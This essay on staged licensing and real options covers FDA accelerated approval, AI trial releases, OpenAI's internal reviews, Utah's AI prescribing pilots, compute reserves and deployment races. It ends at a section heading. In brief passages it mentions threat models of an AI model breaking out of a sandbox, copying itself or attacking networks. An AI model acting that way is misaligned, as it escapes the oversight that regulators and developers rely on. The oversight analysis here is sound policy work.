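Companies that develop products often use a "stage-gate" process, in which managers review a project's business case at each gate before releasing more money. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) describes three patterns in how the former phone maker Sony Ericsson used this process, all of which also appeared in data from a second company. Early on, uncertainty was so high that hardly anything could disprove a business case. Later, better information was available, but people were focused on finishing, which discouraged them from updating the case. When somebody did revise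 a case downwards, the extra attention from the rest of the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely.

The last pattern is the most awkward for a regulator. At these companies, bad news may have brought help, when one would expect it to bring scrutiny and then a stop. The first two patterns also make learning early less effective as a remedy, because the cheap stages come when evidence is weakest.

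Gates can also lead companies to drop projects that would have succeeded, a possibility that *Get fat fast* considers, particularly where people underestimate the workload at the start. The cancellation rate alone therefore doesn't prove whether reviewers are good or weak. They should be judged by whether they compare what remains to be spent with what remains to be gained.

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether teaching reviewers option theory would help. Amrit Tiwana, Mark Keil and Robert Fichman (2006) tested how managers in 123 firms decide whether to continue troubled software projects. The managers recognised and valued the options embedded in a project, which made them more willing to continue. They valued growth options, such as using the project as a platform for later work, more highly than options to adjust the project itself. But in a 2009 experiment by Christine Denison,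 participants who used an explicit real options analysis escalated their commitment less than those who used net present value, the ordinary method of adding up discounted costs and returns. Denison argued that the analysis made participants think of abandonment.

The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on which option people focus on. Including the value of quitting in an analysis reminds people that they can quit, while the prospect of future growth gives them a reason to stay. Gnutek's experiment supports a modest version of Denison's result. Everyone received the same figures for cash flows, sunk costs and abandonment value. Those using real options abandoned a failing project more often than those using net present value, but no more often than those using payback, a crude method based only on how soon a project returns its cost. A simple hurdle like payback may therefore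 help as much as real options theory.

Abandonment may also be hard because people feel they own what they would be giving up, and no formula removes that feeling. A right to give something up for a fixed price is a "put" option, the reverse of the call option to buy. Guha (2009), in *Two Essays on Escalation of Commitment*, found that managers make worse decisions about puts than about calls, and traced the difference to a feeling of ownership. Staged licensing may create the same feeling, because it gives people something to own before anyone has to decide whether to take it away.

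### Drugs that patients use before the proof arrives

The longest-running precedent is accelerated drug approval in the United States. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial while patients take the drug. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

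Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how hard it can be to withdraw a drug's approval. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The maker requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, about four years after the trial failed. The drug could cause blood clots and depression, and Fortune (2023) reports that FDA staff had seen no upside to keeping it available. Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the agency formally forced off the market. Earlier makers had withdrawn theirs once the FDA made its intentions clear.

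Makena's approval met several requirements of a sound option by specifying an action, an agency with the power to take it, and a trial that would serve as the trigger. But sales continued by default while people argued over what the trial meant, so the maker gained from every month of delay.

Many other drugmakers were late even in producing the evidence. Of the 278 accelerated approvals granted up to the end of 2021, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, according to the health department inspector general's report *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Over four years, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

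A study led by Anjali Deshmukh found that 54 of 100 confirmatory trials due to finish by September 2021 were late. Half of the late trials had since finished, typically a year after the deadline, according to HCPLive. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* that the makers faced few consequences.

A regulator who treats an overdue trial as merely missing evidence is being too generous. Companies with good results have every reason to hurry, so a delay suggests that the results may be poor. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* followed 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval. Those with the greatest benefit tended to win it soonest, while those with low benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer.

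The inspector general found that the FDA or drugmakers had withdrawn 13 percent of all accelerated approvals. Half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021, in the last year or so of a thirty-year programme, which suggests that withdrawals depended on the level of scrutiny as well as the quality of the drugs. The 13 percent figure therefore may not mean that the FDA chose well at the start.

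In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a drug's confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the old withdrawal procedure as lengthy and too tightly constrained by law, and notes that makers can still appeal under the new one, on a shorter timetable. The trial requirement probably matters more, because a trial that has already enrolled its patients is much harder to postpone than one the maker has only promised, and because it is difficult to recruit patients who could simply buy the drug.

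Despite these failures, the programme has done a great deal of good. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* lists pembrolizumab, which became an essential treatment for melanoma and lung cancer, among the programme's successes. A rule that withheld every such drug until the final trial was complete would have greatly harmed patients with fatal diseases.

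### Who loses when a regulator withdraws permission

Refusing a product before it goes on sale disappoints one company, but withdrawing it later also hurts the people who have come to depend on it and the investors who paid for its growth. Some of that harm is real, and a careful regulator should take it into account.

Suppose a product will do 20 units more harm than good over its remaining life. A regulator who knew this in advance would refuse to license it. After a month's trial, withdrawing the product would disrupt its users and cause 5 units of harm, so the regulator should still withdraw it. After two years, when users have rebuilt their work around it, withdrawal would cause 30 units of harm, and the regulator should leave it on the market. The evidence about the product is the same at both reviews, and the decision changes only because the second review came after users had come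 to depend on it. This resembles the three-stage project, except that here other people's commitments lower the standard for continuing.

Investors' losses are a weaker reason not to withdraw a licence, since the licence was conditional when they invested. But investors can pay for lawyers, and their losses are easy to publicise. Patients taking Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, had nothing to switch to, which made its withdrawal look cruel even though it didn't work. When the FDA announced the decision, its commissioner, Robert Califf, called it "tragic" that researchers had found no effective treatment for preventing premature birth.

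A regulator can limit the harm to users from withdrawing a product by keeping the number of users small until the important evidence is in, or by making sure from the first day that users have an alternative they can return to. Both approaches reduce what people gain from the product in the meantime.

### Trial release of AI systems

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar two-step licence for AI. The regulator either approves a system or first requires a trial on a set number of users. After the trial, the regulator allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

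Guerreiro and colleagues base their case for licensing on the assumption that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their systems will do. Economists usually deal with pollution by taxing the damage, so that the polluter takes it into account. But a developer who sincerely expects little harm also expects little tax, and so releases too much too soon. The regulator could instead tax expected harm in advance, but it can't see what the developer believes, and such a tax may also lead to too much experimenting. The regulator avoids both problems by setting the size of the trial directly.

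The chance that a trial teaches anything depends on its size. In the model, a trial with μ users yields information with probability

(μ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of an answer, and α governs how quickly smaller trials become informative. If κ is a million and α is ½, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of yielding an answer, and one with 250,000 users has a 50 percent chance. If κ equals the whole population, only full release is sure to settle the matter. Some harms may well be like that, such as the effect of AI on elections, where the damage comes from many people using it at once.

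A trial can be much better than either a ban or full release. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that releasing it would bring society a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a harm of 200 if it is dangerous. A ban has a value of zero, and the regulator learns nothing from it. Full release loses 50 on average. A trial on a tenth of the population loses 5 on average, but if it shows whether the system is safe, the regulator can release the system only when it is. The trial is therefore worth 50 − 5 = 45. This is the best argument for staging, and it holds even if the regulator is fairly weak. If the regulator has a probability q of failing to stop a dangerous system, the trial is worth 45 − 100q, which is better than a ban until q reaches 45 percent.

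Guerreiro and colleagues assume that q is zero, so the regulator in their model can reverse a release completely, and a withdrawn system does no further harm. They cite pilot programmes for self-driving cars and the "sandboxes" that more than 50 financial regulators now run, where firms try out new services on a limited number of customers. The regulator can stop either kind of trial by ending the service. A developer that has published a model's weights can't stop its use this way. Even a regulator with full legal power to withdraw a product can take years to do so, as happened with Makena.

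Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, asks when a trial is the right response. A regulator can make two mistakes, blocking a good technology or allowing a bad one, and the right response depends on how their expected losses compare. The regulator should show a red light now if allowing a bad technology would be far worse, and a green light if blocking a good one would be far worse. In between is an amber zone where it is better to wait and monitor.

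The amber zone covers the cases where a test result could change the regulator's decision. Suppose a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and a test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. After a clean result, there is still a 10 percent chance of danger. If wrongly allowing the system would do more than nine times as much harm as wrongly blocking it, even a clean result would not justify release, so the regulator may as well refuse today. If it would do less than a ninth as much harm, even a bad result would not justify refusal. The amber zone lies between those limits, and it disappears if the test is no better than a coin toss. Kaivanto concludes that the same happens when the public stops trusting the science, and each side then goes straight to red or green depending on which mistake it fears more.

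A sandbox, in this account, keeps a system in the amber zone by limiting how long the trial lasts and how many people it reaches, which limits the harm from wrongly allowing it. Kaivanto warns that this approach has limits that matter especially for general-purpose models. Capping a trial at a thousand users limits the damage from bad medical advice, but it does much less against a model that could help one of those users build a weapon, or one that might break out of the sandbox on its own.

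### Reviews inside an AI company

OpenAI now runs its own staged process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with one review before staff use and another before release. Models train without live internet access, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

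The middle stage has already proved useful. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described giving a limited number of staff a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Limited access revealed problems that shelving the model would not have, with less risk than a wide release.

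There are also signs that OpenAI's reviewers use their authority. A board committee can hold back a release on safety grounds. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". But asking for a delay is easier than ending a project, because the company keeps the model and expects to sell it later. These cases don't show what would happen if a review found that a finished model should never be released.

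That outcome is unlikely because the company pays for training before the release review. Suppose training a model costs 100 and launching it costs 20. At the release review, the company gains by launching any model worth more than 20 to it, even one it would never have trained had it known the result. At a review before training, the threshold would be the full 120. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moves in this direction, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI describes a full "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind required in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

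Engineers who use a model every day also come to depend on it. They will resist giving it up, and the company's own research slows if they do. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a fixed wait before this dependence forms. A developer would file a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and for a set number of days staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Because it is fixed, nobody can negotiate a shorter one when the early results look good. A fixed wait also delays harmless models unnecessarily, so the proposal covers only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait.

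Under proposals for public licensing, the company would no longer control the review. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American plan, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and set required safeguards for each, as they already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens. Examiners would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do. This would help with the problem that Klingebiel and Esser found, because an examiner who has watched a project from the start can compare the current business case with the original one. It could also make the problem worse if the examiners come to see the project as partly theirs. Any such licence would also need to cover use inside the company, as Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. A licence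 that begins at public release would miss the stage where OpenAI found its failures.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a looser version in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each threshold only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The proposal describes how permission would grow, which is the easy half of a staged licence. But it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

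### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is already running staged licences for AI in medicine. Since December 2025 it has let a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* presents the pilot as a way to prevent missed doses and spare doctors routine work. Fortune (2026) reported that physician groups warned the pilot put patients at risk. Doctors check the first 250 renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* adds that the initial check covers the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

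In October 2026 the state went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, so a mistake should rarely do lasting damage.

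If doctors find no serious error among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. That is reasonable evidence for acne cream but would be poor evidence for a heart drug. The total number of patients also only goes up, so a schedule based on it can loosen oversight but can't tighten it.

DevStyler describes a Utah renewal pilot with a stricter design. The AI must agree with the reviewing doctors on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, then 99 percent of the next 1,000, before the state relies on monthly samples. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would have about a 13 percent chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing both. But the test is only reliable if the doctors pay attention, and a doctor who has approved 200 sensible renewals in a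 row may not read the next one closely.

Staged licensing tests a system before it enters a new stage, so the test can miss problems that arise later. Suppose a software update raises an AI prescribing system's rate of serious errors to 1 percent, and doctors check a sample of 20 prescriptions a week. They have an 18 percent chance of seeing an error in the first week and need about four weeks for a better than even chance. A single error would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, so they would probably wait for another.

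The state would need a rule for tightening oversight again. For example, after two serious errors within any four weeks of samples, it could require a doctor to approve every prescription until another 100 patients had passed without a serious error. A substantial update to the AI could restart the count, since the first 500 patients tested a different system. The rule would work only if doctors were free to resume the reviews at short notice, and somebody would have to pay for their time even in weeks when nothing went wrong.

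## Option hoarding and compute reserves

Utah could keep doctors on call in case its prescribing AI got worse, though it might never need them. Suppose the standby costs 10 a year, the AI has a 5 percent chance of going wrong in any year, and the doctors would then prevent harm of 400. The standby is worth 20 a year, so the state should pay for it. If the chance were 1 percent, the standby would be worth only 4 a year, and paying for it would be hoarding, which means acquiring or keeping an option that costs more to hold than it is likely to be worth.

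A quiet year doesn't show that the money was wasted, any more than a house that hasn't burned down shows that its owner should have skipped the insurance. The test looks forward. An option is worth holding for another year if

p × q × G > c

where p is the chance that the need arises, q is the chance that the holder then uses the option, G is how much better that would be than the next best response, and c is the holding cost. If Utah's officials would hesitate half the time, even the first standby is worth only 10, exactly what it costs. An official who defends a reserve by describing a terrible emergency has dealt with part of G and left out everything else.

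### The shrinking doors

People sometimes keep options open even when this calculation clearly favors giving them up. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested this with a computer game. Each player had 100 clicks and saw three doors. Clicking a door opened a room, where each click paid a random amount, about 3 cents on average. Moving to another room used a click and paid nothing.

For half the players, every click shrank the doors they were ignoring by a fifteenth of their original width. Clicking a shrinking door restored it to full size, but a door ignored for 15 clicks vanished for good. These players changed rooms 16.7 times on average, against 7.5 times for players whose doors stayed put. All three rooms paid the same on average, so the most profitable strategy was to pick one and stay there. Players with shrinking doors earned 14 percent less than they would have with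 that strategy, and the others earned 8 percent less.

Shin and Ariely acknowledge that players had to look around to find out what the rooms paid, so the lost money doesn't prove that anybody behaved foolishly. In a second experiment, they therefore told some players that the averages were identical and let others practise first. Both groups switched less overall, but the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. The effect also persisted in a third experiment, when each move cost an extra 3 cents.

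Players might have switched because they valued flexibility, or simply because they disliked watching something disappear. The fourth experiment tried to separate these explanations by letting some players bring back a vanished door for a fee of 0, 6 or 30 cents. Players who could do this for free lost no flexibility when a door vanished, but they still switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players who couldn't recover a lost one. The size of the fee made no detectable difference. Shin and Ariely concluded that aversion to loss was the stronger motive. But with only 91 players in five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest desire for flexibility.

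### When keeping doors open makes sense

Two other teams have reproduced the basic effect, and both sets of results make it look less foolish. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. They expected players to give up on some doors once there were too many to look after. When all nine rooms offered equal rewards, players didn't do this, and they still changed rooms about four times in the last ten clicks, when switching could hardly benefit them. But when some rooms offered five times as much as others, players found the good ones and let most of the bad ones go. They had one to three doors left at the end, compared with four to six when the rewards were equal.

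Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, questioned whether keeping options open is irrational. An animal that eats its way through one patch of food will need another, so it has good reason to keep other patches available. The researchers told 63 students that they were visiting three casinos. They said that a slot machine's payouts would rise with use in one casino, fall in another and stay level in the third, but the payouts actually followed the same pattern in all three. Students worked much harder to save rooms they risked losing when they expected their current machine's payouts to fall, which is sensible. They still made some effort to save rooms when they expected the payouts to rise. Neth and colleagues suggest that this may be sensible too, because people can seldom be sure that a good option will stay good.

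Keeping every room open also spread students' clicks too thinly for them to learn which room was best. In the last 25 clicks at the casino with supposedly falling payouts, students with threatened rooms earned about 56 points a play, compared with about 58 at the other two casinos.

Navarro et al. (2018) ran similar games in which the payoffs could change over time. A standard learning model described people's choices very well except when options could vanish. In those games, their choices differed systematically from the model's predictions.

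The players in these experiments spent their own clicks, could see what each move used up and knew when the game would end. A minister spends other people's money and may never see the harm that builds up while an option stays open, which could make hoarding worse. But finance ministries look for idle assets to cut, a check the players didn't face, and this could reduce hoarding. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger. They do show that people can put effort into an option only because it might disappear. Officials face that kind of threat whenever a legal power is about to lapse or a budget must be spent by March.

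Ejova and colleagues found that people let options go when they could see which ones were worse. This is probably the most useful result for policy because it suggests a remedy. Government departments rarely get a score for each option they hold, so someone has to estimate the scores.

### Why five options aren't worth five times one

Options often do the same job, so adding up their separate values can overstate what they are worth together. Suppose an agency has a 20 percent chance of urgently needing to test a dangerous AI model, and the tests would be worth 100. Its own computers would be available and working 90 percent of the time, so on their own they are worth 18. A contract with a cloud company would come through 80 percent of the time, so on its own it is worth 16. These add up to 34, but even guaranteed access to computers would be worth only 20.

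If the two options fail independently, at least one will work 98 percent of the time, and together they are worth 19.6, only 1.6 more than the first alone. If each costs 3 a year, either is worth holding alone, but holding both is hoarding because the second costs more than it adds. The second may add even less than 1.6, since one power cut or cyberattack could disable both.

Winter and Bullock argue for almost unlimited spending on optionality, but every measure on a long list can look worthwhile on its own even when most of the list adds very little.

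Some options are worth little without each other. To test a company's model, for example, an agency needs both a legal right to access it and computers to run the tests. An agency that has only one of these should usually get the other before adding a second version of the one it has.

### Four kinds of compute reserve

People use "compute reserve" and similar terms for at least four arrangements. The last two in this table are reserves only in a loose sense.

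| Arrangement | What the machines do in ordinary times | Example | What releases them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle emergency capacity | Nothing | Spare machines held in case of a cyberattack | An emergency |
| Callable capacity | Other people's work | The planned US National Strategic Computing Reserve | A decision to activate the reserve |
| Promised safety share | Safety research | OpenAI's pledge of 2023 | Nothing, since researchers should have it all along |
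| Public research computers | Academic and start-up projects | The US National AI Research Resource pilot | Approval of a project |

The best-documented plan for computing capacity that can be called up when needed grew out of the pandemic. In March 2020, American agencies, universities and companies began lending supercomputers to researchers studying Covid-19, and they had a working system for sharing the machines within a week. By October 2021 the group had 43 members with a combined capacity of more than 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion calculations a second, and had supported over 100 projects. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint, proposed making the arrangement permanent.

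The blueprint was modelled on the Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships the government can call on in wartime. Federal agencies would get funding for about 20 percent more computing capacity than they needed. They could use it for ordinary research, but in an emergency they would have to hand over a much larger share of their machines. A programme office and a shared software platform would cost $2 million a year each. An agency that spends $100 million a year on computing would need another $20 million for the extra capacity, though most of that would pay for useful research in years without a disaster.

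The blueprint covers most of what an option needs. It calls for a separate federal body to approve activation, at least one exercise a year, and criteria for starting and stopping, but it leaves the programme office to write those criteria later.

Almost three years later, in August 2024, 20 experts met to rehearse how the reserve would respond to a gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) records that the reserve wasn't yet operating and that nobody had settled how large a crisis should activate it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had over a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, too many for each one to activate the reserve, but waiting for another Covid-19 would set the threshold too high.

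The experts thought they could solve the technical problems fairly quickly. Legal authority was the bigger obstacle, because an agency might need months, and possibly a new law, to get permission to share its machines, even in a crisis. Cohen and Patel recommend arranging this permission beforehand, and until somebody does, the government has a list of computers it has no option to use.

The compute reserve now has a pilot office, which held a workshop in March 2025. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that hosts the office, compares the reserve to the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's store of emergency medicines, and lists "pre-approved access protocols" among its goals. The Merchant Marine is a better comparison, because comparing the reserve to the stockpile implies that the hard part is owning the equipment.

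Public research computers, unlike an emergency reserve, should be busy every day. The National AI Research Resource pilot gives academics computing power, models and data that they couldn't otherwise afford. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed that the pilot work with leading technology companies to widen that access, and GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* notes that start-ups were to benefit as well. A government could count these machines as part of an emergency reserve only if their users agreed in advance to give up their access in a crisis.

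The plan also suggested developing spot and forward markets for computing power, according to MeriTalk. In a forward market, a buyer agrees today on a price for capacity to be delivered later. A government could also pay a provider for the right to buy capacity in an emergency. This would be a real option in the strict sense, and the government wouldn't need to own any chips.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

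In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, according to six people familiar with its work. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter. OpenAI also kept "flex" capacity for needs that arose between budgets, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests for it. OpenAI didn't respond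 to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent in a 2026 report, on the oldest hardware.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Either way, the team needed someone powerful to argue for it each quarter, which a firm promise would have made unnecessary.

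The pledge was also hard to break. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could fall far behind and still say it had until July 2027. The announcement also said many teams would contribute, so the company could count safety work done by other teams. After the resignations, OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm, Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. That might be a better way to organise the work, but it makes the share even harder to measure.

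The words "to date" also mattered because they fixed the amount at 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew 2.5 times a year, that amount would have been 8 percent of it after one year, 3.2 percent after two and about 1.3 percent after three. By now it would be less than 1 percent. OpenAI could probably deliver everything it promised in 2023 with little effect on its other work, and doing so would bring far less influence over the company's direction than people imagined when they heard the figure.

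In practice, management had the option each quarter of handing over the computing power, and other teams kept it by default. A company that meant to bind itself would reverse the default, so that the safety team would get its share automatically and an executive who wanted it back would have to say so in writing. Some proposals go further and make a minimum safety share a condition of training bigger models, though their aim is to pace development.

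A guaranteed share of compute can lead to hoarding too. A team that will lose whatever it doesn't use has the same incentive as a player watching a door shrink, and may run pointless experiments in December to protect its January budget. It would be better to let the team lend out spare capacity and recall it at short notice.

### A reserve that halves every nine months

A reserve of computer chips becomes less important as the rest of the world buys more and better ones, while stored grain and oil keep most of their usefulness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months.

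Suppose a government buys a reserve of computing power equal to 10 percent of one quarter's sales and adds nothing to it. The reserve would equal 5 percent of a quarter's sales after nine months, 2.5 percent after eighteen months, and about 0.6 percent after three years. To stay at 10 percent, the government would have to double its reserve every nine months and own 16 times as much after three years. Better chips would make each unit of computing power cheaper, but the bill would probably still grow.

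The trend may not last. Epoch AI notes that growth has already fallen from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. If the doubling time stretched to eighteen months, the reserve would take that long to fall to 5 percent.

Whether the decline matters depends on what the reserve is for. A reserve bought to run a fixed set of safety tests on a fixed model can still run them in 2029, but one meant to examine the newest models has to keep up with the companies that train them. Those companies' largest sites have been growing even faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 300,000 by June 2025. The Decoder's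 *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total above 15 million in January 2026, so a reserve as large as the September 2024 record would have been less than 0.7 percent of it.

A sensible purchase can therefore turn into a hoard without anybody making a new mistake. Suppose a reserve costs 100, and each nine-month period brings a 10 percent chance of the one emergency it is for. Using it would be worth 600 in the first period, and half as much in each period after that. Ignoring running costs, the reserve is worth

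60 + 27 + 12 + 5 + … ≈ 109

so the government should buy it. If nine months pass without an emergency, the reserve is worth only about 55. A government that could then sell the chips for 60 should sell them, even though the danger is as likely as it ever was. An annual review might easily come too late.

A contract can avoid much of this. If a cloud company promises 2 percent of whatever capacity it has when the government needs it, the reserve grows as the company adds capacity. The government then has to trust the company to deliver, but it doesn't have to keep replacing old machines.

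### Idle or callable

Leaving machines idle is the simplest way to make sure they are available, and the most expensive. Suppose a cluster could earn 100 a year from ordinary users, all of which the owner gives up by keeping it idle. If the owner instead rents it to users who may have to leave at an hour's notice, it might earn 80, so the holding cost is 20. In an emergency, the rented machines start a little late and achieve 90 percent as much as idle ones would, and the interrupted work is worth 30.

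With a 10 percent chance of an emergency in which the idle cluster would prevent harm of 1,000, the two arrangements are worth:

- **Idle:** 10% × 1,000 − 100 = 0
- **Callable:** 10% × (900 − 30) − 20 = 67

If the harm were 10,000, the idle cluster would be worth 900 and the callable one 877. Keeping a cluster idle makes sense only when the first hour is extremely valuable, as it might be if an AI system were spreading through hospital networks. For most other purposes, including nearly all safety testing, an hour's delay matters much less than the rent.

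Callable capacity mainly burdens the people who have to stop work. The National Science and Technology Council admitted that the Covid-19 effort had delayed other science and put a heavy load on the staff who ran it. The researchers whose work was delayed had no warning, and their agreements included no compensation. If people know when they sign up that their work may be stopped, they can save it regularly and pay a lower price, and they have less reason to fight the decision to stop it.

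### What money can't buy in a crisis

The best argument for any reserve is that computing power may not be for sale when a government needs it most. New data centres take a long time to build, and existing ones are under contract to other customers. After a serious AI incident, every company and government would want to check its systems at once. AI companies control much of the capacity and would need it to examine and repair their own models. A government without a prior claim to some of that capacity would have to request it from the firms it might need to investigate.

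The pandemic is a partial counterexample. Governments and companies found a great deal of computing power in a few days without having set any aside, because almost everyone wanted the same thing and few of the owners had anything to lose by helping. This lowers G, the gain from a reserve over the next best response, for natural disasters. The pandemic is weaker evidence about emergencies that the owners' own products may have caused.

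Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer company that advised on the American plan, warned that a crisis might also disable the reserve itself. The company thought providers shouldn't be free to opt out once a request matched a recognised need. If they can opt out, the government can request compute but can't require them to supply it.

Without a rule for when to release it, a compute reserve is a stockpile rather than an option. For AI emergencies, the rule might let the director of the national testing institute take half of a named cluster within an hour if the institute has good reason to suspect that a deployed AI model is copying itself or attacking networks. The testers would keep the machines for 14 days, and a minister would have to approve any extension. If the director hadn't decided within 12 hours of a credible report, the machines would be released automatically.

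"Good reason to suspect" is deliberately a low bar. With the callable cluster, a false alarm costs 30 in interrupted work, while a real emergency makes the machines worth 900, so the director should release them whenever a real emergency is more than about 3 percent likely. Waiting for confirmation would waste much of what the government paid for.

The rule also needs an end date for the reserve. The institute could run a surprise exercise every six months to check whether the cluster is large enough for the models it would have to test. If the machines arrived late or the cluster was too small, the government would have to replace the machines or return them to ordinary users by the end of the quarter.

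## When rivals make waiting worthless

The agency in the safety rule example can wait because nobody else is trying to impose the rule first. A company that holds back a product risks a rival launching first. Suppose the product costs 20 to launch and is equally likely to earn 100 or nothing. Launching today is worth 30 on average. Waiting until demand is clear, and launching only if people want the product, is worth 40. But waiting is better only if the chance of a rival taking the whole market in the meantime is below 25 percent.

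A rival can also make a company wait longer. Suppose the first launch would show everyone whether demand exists, and a company that launched second could still earn 90. Launching second would then be worth 35, so each company would rather the other went first.

In 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed how the fear of coming second makes firms adopt a technology earlier and earlier, until the leader does no better than the follower. In 2002 Helen Weeds studied two firms deciding when to begin research towards a patent that only one could win. Depending on the values assumed in her model, either one firm rushed in ahead of the other, or both waited longer than a firm without a rival would have, because each feared starting a race.

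*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds both patterns in a model of two firms that can each deploy an AI technology now or spend a period testing it. A firm that deploys early wins a larger share of the market, but it also gives its rival evidence about whether the technology is safe. When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, the firms may deploy too soon. When the risk is higher, each may hold back, hoping the other will deploy first. When the risk is higher still, neither deploys early, which is also what they would choose if they decided together. Higher risk discourages early deployment partly because each firm is liable for some of the harm its own system causes.

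### A game that both sides lose

Danger may restrain nobody if the harm falls on everyone alike, whoever causes it. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system. Deploying costs 20. A company that deploys alone wins a prize of 100, and if both deploy they get 50 each. If anyone deploys, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each company 700, which is an average loss of 70 each. One company's average result is:

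| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company deploys | 10 | −40 |
| Company waits | 0 | −70 |

Each company does better by deploying, by 10 if its rival waits and by 30 if its rival deploys. Both therefore deploy and lose 40 each, though they would have lost nothing if both had waited. A company that expects its rival to deploy faces the average loss of 70 whatever it does, so it only compares a prize of 50 with a cost of 20. It would make the same choice if the disaster cost 7,000.

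### Tan's race to general AI

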